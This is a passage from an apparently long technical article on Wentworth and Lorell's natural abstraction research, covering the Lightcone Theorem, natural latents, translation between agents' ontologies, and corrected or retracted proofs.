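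In 2022 Wentworth hoped to use this result to show that natural abstractions have a maximum-entropy form. Given the summary, the state of the system would follow the most spread-out distribution consistent with the averages of a few quantities, each a sum of local terms. Physicists describe a gas at a known temperature this way, with energy as the quantity. Such a summary would be much easier to compute with than an arbitrary function of every variable.

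The argument needed P(X | X₀) to have the same sparse network as the original model. Wentworth's *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) sketches a proof of this in the limit where the sampler runs forever and another redraw no longer changes the distribution. Each redraw uses only a variable's neighbours, so the neighbours should separate it from everything else even once we know X₀. The sketch then applies the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, which turns such separations into a network. This last step is weak because the theorem's standard version requires every combination of values to be possible, and an exactly conserved quantity makes some of them impossible.

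Late that year, Wentworth reported a "satisfying proof of the maxent form" in his annual research update, *The Plan* (2022), and planned to write it up as a paper. By March 2023 he had withdrawn the proof. According to *Natural Abstractions*, he told its authors that his proof of the network claim was incorrect and that the whole maximum-entropy statement had an 80% chance of being wrong.

The five-variable chain shows that the network claim fails for finite T. In the original model, variable 3 separates 2 from 4. If we know that 3 is +, then 4 is + with probability 0.9, whatever 2 is. Suppose we run the sampler for two steps from a state in which 1, 3 and 5 are +, − and +. Given this start, the final values of 2 and 4 are independent, because the sampler drew them separately. But it then drew 3 using both. If 3 and 2 are both +, then 4 is + with probability 0.66. If 3 is + and 2 is −, the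 probability that 4 is + rises to 0.98, because 3 was unlikely to come out + unless 4 was +. So 2 and 4 are dependent once we know 3, and the network for P(X | X₀) needs a link between them that the original model doesn't have.

This doesn't settle the limiting claim. If the sampler runs forever on this chain, it erases the starting state and samples from the model's own distribution, which has the right network. The claim matters for infinite networks, where some information about the starting state can survive.

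The Lightcone Theorem offers a way round the problem. In equilibrium, a Gibbs sampler run backwards is also a Gibbs sampler, with its redraws in reverse order. We can therefore swap X₀ and X in the theorem, and regions of X₀ at least 2T apart are independent given X. Now treat X as the unknown parameter and the regions of X₀ as the data. Λ is exactly a sufficient statistic for this problem, since it contains everything in X₀ that bears on X. If it has few enough dimensions, the generalised theorem implies that it is equivalent to a sum

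f₁(R₁) + f₂(R₂) + … + fₘ(Rₘ),

plus a limited number of exceptions, where each Rᵢ here is the starting state of one region. Magnetisation is a sum of this kind, and so is the vote x₁ + 2x₃ + x₅. Wentworth thought that a version of the maximum-entropy form would follow, though not as neat a one as he had hoped for the year before.

The argument has several gaps, and Wentworth acknowledged "a lot of handwaving". It ignores the sites between the regions. It assumes that Λ has few dimensions, but why the summary is small is a large part of what natural abstraction is meant to explain. It also requires an exact summary, and the exact Λ may not shrink at all, as the seven classes showed. Wentworth expected small errors in the assumptions to cause only small errors in the conclusion, but had no proof of this for Λ. The generalised theorem deals with smooth functions of continuous variables, so it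 doesn't apply directly to an Ising model.

The number of regions is also a problem. If each region counts as one data point, the theorem allows as many exceptions as Λ has dimensions. With nine large regions and a ten-dimensional Λ, every region could be an exception, and the theorem would guarantee nothing about any of them. Wentworth's stated condition was much looser: Λ should have at most half as many dimensions as the system has variables.

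*KPD is a weak obstruction* also questions the exponential form, arguing that compression needs a weaker assumption than independence. If the order of the data doesn't matter, an agent may be able to replace them with a few sums of powers, and some models that allow this have power-law distributions instead of exponential ones. The argument relies on symmetry between the data points, which the chunks of a gear mostly lack, but it is still a reason not to assume that every small summary has the form Wentworth wanted.

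None of these proposals came with a bound on its error. Wentworth and Lorell's later theory of natural latents has theorems that allow for approximation.

### Does the theorem do any of the work?

The commenter who was puzzled by Wentworth's surprise also objected that the theorem only lets us discard information that could never have been relevant. Wentworth replied that the sampler also discards much of X₀ itself, including information that could have been relevant but that noise almost always wipes out. In a magnet at low temperature, an isolated − site among + neighbours could in principle flip them, but the sampler nearly always resets it first.

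The commenter then asked why the theorem was needed, since any Gibbs sampler started in equilibrium discards information in this way. Wentworth answered with the comparison to a die of unknown bias. Once we know Λ, we can reason about each distant region without considering the others. This is a real benefit, but it is separate from compression. The theorem guarantees that distant regions are independent given Λ, even if Λ is as large as X₀. Any reduction in size comes from the sampler's noise, which the theorem does not address.

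Another objection was that we can draw the regions anywhere, as long as they are far enough apart. A region might contain half of one gear and half of another, and a summary that depended on such choices would have the same defect as the Telephone Theorem's. The exact Λ avoids this problem because its definition doesn't use regions. Only the mesoscale approximation uses them, and Wentworth hoped that different choices would give nearly the same Λ, at least for large enough T.

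The commenter saw that this reply creates another problem, because Λ can't be used to identify the right boundaries if every way of drawing them gives the same Λ. Wentworth agreed that Λ is "just the whole bag of abstractions (at a certain scale), unfactored". He said he had a separate argument for splitting it into individual concepts, which the post doesn't include. In the chain, for example, we can describe the seven classes by the sums x₁ + x₃ and x₃ + x₅, or by the vote x₁ + 2x₃ + x₅ and the difference x₁ − x₅. The definition of Λ gives no reason to prefer either description. Similarly, the redundancy of a gear's speed and temperature gives no reason to prefer them over a weighted sum of the two.

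The statistician Cosma Shalizi had already defined a summary that comes in separate pieces, called local causal states. They apply to systems that change over time, and they use the real light cones of the process, where Wentworth uses those of a sampler. A point's past light cone contains everything that could have influenced it, and its future light cone contains everything it could influence. Two past light cones count as the same state if they give the same distribution for the future light cone. Shalizi applies the rule that defines Λ to each point in space and time instead of to the whole system, which gives a map with a state at every location. He conjectured that this map has the structure of a graphical model, which is close to what Wentworth wanted from his network claim. But a location is not a concept either, and someone looking for the gear in such a map would still have to work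 out which points belong together.

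## Does the theorem help to translate between ontologies?

Λ lumps together every abstraction at a given scale. In December 2023, seven months after the Lightcone Theorem, Wentworth and Lorell introduced a test that applies to one candidate concept, or latent variable, at a time. A latent variable satisfies mediation over two parts of the world, R₁ and R₂, if the parts are independent once we know its value. It satisfies redundancy if we can work out its value from either part alone. A latent variable that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent.

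For two distant patches of a gear, speed and temperature together are approximately a natural latent, since either patch reveals both, and only unrelated jitter is left once we know them. The weighted sum of speed and temperature satisfies redundancy but not mediation, because the patches still share a speed that the sum doesn't reveal. But the test doesn't single out speed and temperature as the two variables to use. Their sum and difference together are just as natural, since we can calculate either pair from the other.

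### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probability to every combination of R₁ and R₂. Each explains the connection between the two parts with a latent that has mediation, but their latents may differ. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, exactly when hers also has redundancy.

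Alice needs redundancy because Bob could use either R₁ or R₂ as his latent. R₁ works because R₂ can't reveal anything more about R₁ to someone who already knows R₁, and R₂ works for the same reason. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, then each part alone determines her latent.

The other direction follows from a result that Wentworth and Lorell call "Mediator Determines Redund". Let M be any latent with mediation and C any latent with redundancy. Write H(C | M) for the average number of bits of uncertainty about C that remain after we learn M, which is zero when M determines C. Suppose that R₁ and R₂ still share at most ε_med bits of information once we know M, and that each part alone leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about C. We can split the uncertainty about C into what R₁ would resolve and what it wouldn't:

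H(C | M) = I(C; R₁ | M) + H(C | M, R₁).

The last term is at most ε_red, because R₁ alone nearly determines C. For the other term, adding R₂ to C can only increase the information shared with R₁, so

I(C; R₁ | M) ≤ I(R₂; R₁ | M) + I(C; R₁ | M, R₂) ≤ ε_med + ε_red.

Here the second ε_red appears because R₂ leaves at most that much uncertainty about C for R₁ to resolve. Altogether,

H(C | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

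With no errors, M determines C exactly.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is zero. The first batch determines its own median, and the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's first median to within about 0.12 bits. Counting the two redundancy errors separately tightens the bound to 0.058 bits, because one of them is zero. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

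The theorem guarantees only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't, and each determines the other only if both are natural. One direction could be enough for alignment. A commenter on the paper by Wentworth and Lorell described an AI that gathers new observations and has a latent that mediates between them. If a human concept is redundant across those observations, people could in principle work out its value from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. But the commenter also pointed out that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining.

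Exact natural latents are rare. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects the two conditions to older measures of common information. The Gács–Körner measure counts only what each variable determines on its own, while Wyner's measures how much information a latent must contain to make the variables independent. An exact natural latent exists only if the two measures agree, and for most distributions they don't. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) adds that 1% noise is enough to make them differ. If a written record of a coin toss is wrong 1% of the time, only a constant can be computed exactly both from the toss alone and from the record alone. The toss is still a good approximate natural latent, with a redundancy error of 0.08 bits.

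### What Λ has to contain

Wentworth and Lorell don't use the Lightcone Theorem in the 2025 paper, so the following inference isn't theirs, but it needs only one step. Given Λ, regions of the sampler's final state that are at least 2T links apart are exactly independent. Λ is therefore a mediator with ε_med = 0. If a concept C is readable from each of two such regions to within ε_red bits, then

H(C | Λ) ≤ 2ε_red.

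Suppose the magnet is below its critical temperature, and someone who looks at either one of two distant patches gets the direction of magnetisation wrong one time in a thousand. Each patch then leaves at most 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the direction, so Λ leaves at most 0.023 bits. This bound holds even if we don't know how to write Λ down. It also holds for every T up to half the distance between the patches, so concepts that can be read from widely separated places must remain in Λ through many sampling steps.

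The same reasoning gives a test for the approximate summaries that Wentworth wanted. If a simpler summary replaces Λ, any dependence it leaves between distant regions adds to the bound. In the five-variable chain at T = 2, variables 1 and 5 share 0.125 bits, but only about 0.007 bits once we know the vote x₁ + 2x₃ + x₅. The vote is a good mediator at T = 2, even though keeping only the slowest patterns of the transition matrix produced negative probabilities there. A summary can separate distant regions well without giving an accurate distribution for the whole system.

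The converse of the inference fails, because Λ may not be readable from either region. In the chain, Λ takes 2.33 bits to specify, and learning the final value of variable 1 still leaves 1.92 bits of uncertainty. Since every combination of values for variables 1 and 5 is possible, only a constant concept is exactly readable from both. But Λ is far from constant, because it also has to account for statistical connections that can't be determined with certainty from either variable.

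Λ also isn't necessarily a function of another agent's latent, even when that agent uses the same theorem. Suppose Alice's sampler redraws variables 2 and 4 first, as before, while Bob's redraws 1, 3 and 5 first. Bob's sampler overwrites the three starting values that Alice's Λ depends on, and his Λ depends only on the starting values of 2 and 4. His Λ has four possible values and Alice's has seven, so his can't determine hers, even though both agents model the chain correctly and both latents make variables 1 and 5 independent.

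The Lightcone Theorem narrows the search for shared concepts, because any concept that is readable in two distant places must be nearly a function of Λ, whichever order the sampler uses. Someone who has computed Λ still has to find its redundant parts and then work out which human words, if any, refer to them. Neither theorem supplies that matching, which is the last step of ontology identification.

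### Resampling in the later work

In 2024, Wentworth and Lorell used resampling again, this time to calculate natural latents without guessing them in advance. They redraw all the variables once, simultaneously, each from its distribution given the old values of the others. The redrawn copy, X′, serves as a latent for the original variables. As in the earlier resampling argument, this should preserve any concept that can be read from each variable and replace the noise.

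Unlike a step of the Lightcone sampler, this redraws neighbours together, so X′ usually doesn't follow the model's distribution. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless proved that if any latent over three or more variables has small errors ε_med and ε_red, then the errors of X′ are at most 9ε_med + 7ε_red. Redundancy here is slightly weaker than in the translation theorem: each variable must give nearly as much information about the latent as all of them do together, even if no single variable determines it. The guarantee is most useful for showing that no very good natural latent exists, which follows if X′ is a poor one.

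One test of the construction used 24 noisy measurements of a single quantity drawn from a standard normal distribution, each with an error of standard deviation 0.5. The true quantity mediates perfectly but has a redundancy error of 2.139 bits, because all 24 measurements together give 3.30 bits about it and a single one gives only 1.16. X′, calculated without using the true quantity, had a redundancy error of 2.131 bits and a mediation error of 0.001. The guarantee implies that no latent for these measurements has both errors below about 0.13 bits. Grouping the measurements into two sets of twelve reduces the redundancy error much more, to 0.49 bits for the true quantity.

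Wentworth once thought of ruling out better latents as the central use, but later came to see it as an unusual thing to want. He now expected researchers to find a candidate variable inside a model by any method, then check whether it has mediation and redundancy. This makes Λ less central, because researchers can test a candidate directly without running a sampler. Someone might still use the construction to design a toy environment with known natural latents.

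A separate claim about resampling failed. It appeared in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which Wentworth and Lorell published in August 2025. Suppose R₁ and R₂ give nearly the same information about a latent, and we redraw the latent using only R₁, leaving the observed variables unchanged. The paper claimed that the new latent would still be nearly redundant, with at most nine times the original error. Wentworth and Lorell measured error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another.

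Wentworth and Lorell's proof first scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then replaced the divergence with a squared distance, which is accurate when two distributions are almost equal. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake that October. The approximation is accurate only when the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities is close to 1, and the scaling leaves that ratio unchanged because it shrinks both by the same factor. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 might become 0.0002 and 0.0001, which are very close together, but one is still twice the other. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and further work produced examples in which it could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they were more than 80% sure the flaw was fatal for a large part of their theory.

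At the end of October, Lorell proved a version of the claim with another measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, which limits how errors from successive steps add up. After the latent is redrawn from one part, each of its mediation and redundancy errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell wasn't sure that this was the right measure for natural latents in general.

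The failed claim mattered because *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* relied on it in trying to show that every approximate stochastic natural latent comes with a deterministic one. R₁ and R₂ give the same information about a stochastic natural latent, but don't necessarily determine its value. For example, a foggy mirror and goose pimples might give the same information about a room's temperature, but neither reveals it exactly. Stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but the translation theorem needs a deterministic one, whose value R₁ and R₂ each nearly determine. The theorem's proof doesn't use the failed claim.

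Lorell (2026) proved this in August 2026, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, using large language models and the proof checker Lean. For any two observed variables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total KL error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Contributors soon reduced the constant to 698 and then to 96, and one found that it can't be lower than about 1.95. Even with a constant of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits only guarantees that some deterministic latent has an error below 0.96 bits. That doesn't help with a yes-or-no concept, which carries at most 1 bit of information.

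Wentworth also returned to the question of why so much information disappears. His *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, which was online by November 2025, considers random functions from a million input bits to one output bit. For almost all of them, someone who knows the function and all but 50 of the inputs typically has less than 10⁻¹⁵ bits of information about the output, and so can predict it hardly better than by tossing a coin. Since any real observer is missing some inputs, useful concepts must come from the rare functions that are insensitive to most of their inputs, such as the energy of a gas.

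The post doesn't mention the Lightcone Theorem or resampling, and it leaves open how to characterise insensitive functions. It recalls a result that weighted votes are, in one technical sense, the least sensitive functions with a binary output, which fits the vote that lasts longest in the five-variable chain. A commenter showed that a conserved quantity can still be useless as a shared concept. If each step turns over an even number of coins in a long row, the number of heads stays even or stays odd, but someone who sees every coin except one can't tell which.

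### Do real agents meet the conditions?

The translation theorem tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, from June 2024, shows how badly it can fail when their predictions differ. In its example, a channel carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, but assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to a fault that makes the output independent of the input. Bob is almost certain that the channel has this fault, and assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to it working.

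The KL divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with a million. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message, while Bob's is empty. Both are excellent approximations; Bob's, for example, has a mediation error of about 10⁻⁹ bits. With longer messages and suitably chosen probabilities, the difference between the latents can grow exponentially with the divergence, even as their errors shrink towards zero.

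Some commenters doubted that this was a defect. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, and Alice and Bob really do disagree about whether the channel works. On this view, the fault is in using KL divergence to measure how similar two agents' beliefs are. Another suggestion was that a realistic agent would look for a separate latent for each hypothesis instead of one for the mixture.

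Wentworth and Lorell found partial remedies. In July 2024 they showed that if both agents use the latent X′, a bound on the difference between their predictions also limits the difference between what their latents imply about the world. This limit grows with the number of variables. In August, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* (2024) showed that a latent that is approximately natural for a mixture of distributions is also approximately natural for each distribution separately, provided that small changes in the mixture's weights leave the latent's errors unchanged to first order. For redundancy, the error for one distribution is at most the mixture's error divided by that distribution's weight. With a weight of 2⁻⁵⁰, this bound is about 10¹⁵ times the mixture's error, so the result offers little protection in the channel example.

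Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into parts. Suppose the world consists of three independent fair bits, S, A and B. Alice divides it into two overlapping parts, one containing S and A and the other S and B. For her, S is an exact natural latent. Bob puts S in one part and both A and B in the other. His parts are independent, so he needs no latent. They agree about every probability, but Alice's concept has no counterpart in Bob's model. The Lightcone Theorem requires a similar agreement about the network, which determines which regions count as distant.

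Some evidence suggests that AI systems converge on shared concepts anyway. Wentworth and Lorell point to interpretable structure inside neural networks, the successful merging of separately trained networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues which suggests that different networks largely share representations. But most of these systems learn from text and images that people produced, so they may have copied human concepts that a mind with other data would never form. Ziyin and Chuang give a reason to think that shared data isn't the only explanation. They explain a 2025 proof that, in a simple class of linear networks, two networks of different sizes trained on different data learn the same representation up to a rotation. Most of the equally good solutions don't match, so the agreement comes from the training method, stochastic gradient descent, and might not extend to a mind that learns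 differently. The proof also suggests at least six ways to break the match. Even where the match holds, a rotation can turn speed and temperature into two mixtures of them, so a researcher would still have to find the directions that correspond to human concepts.
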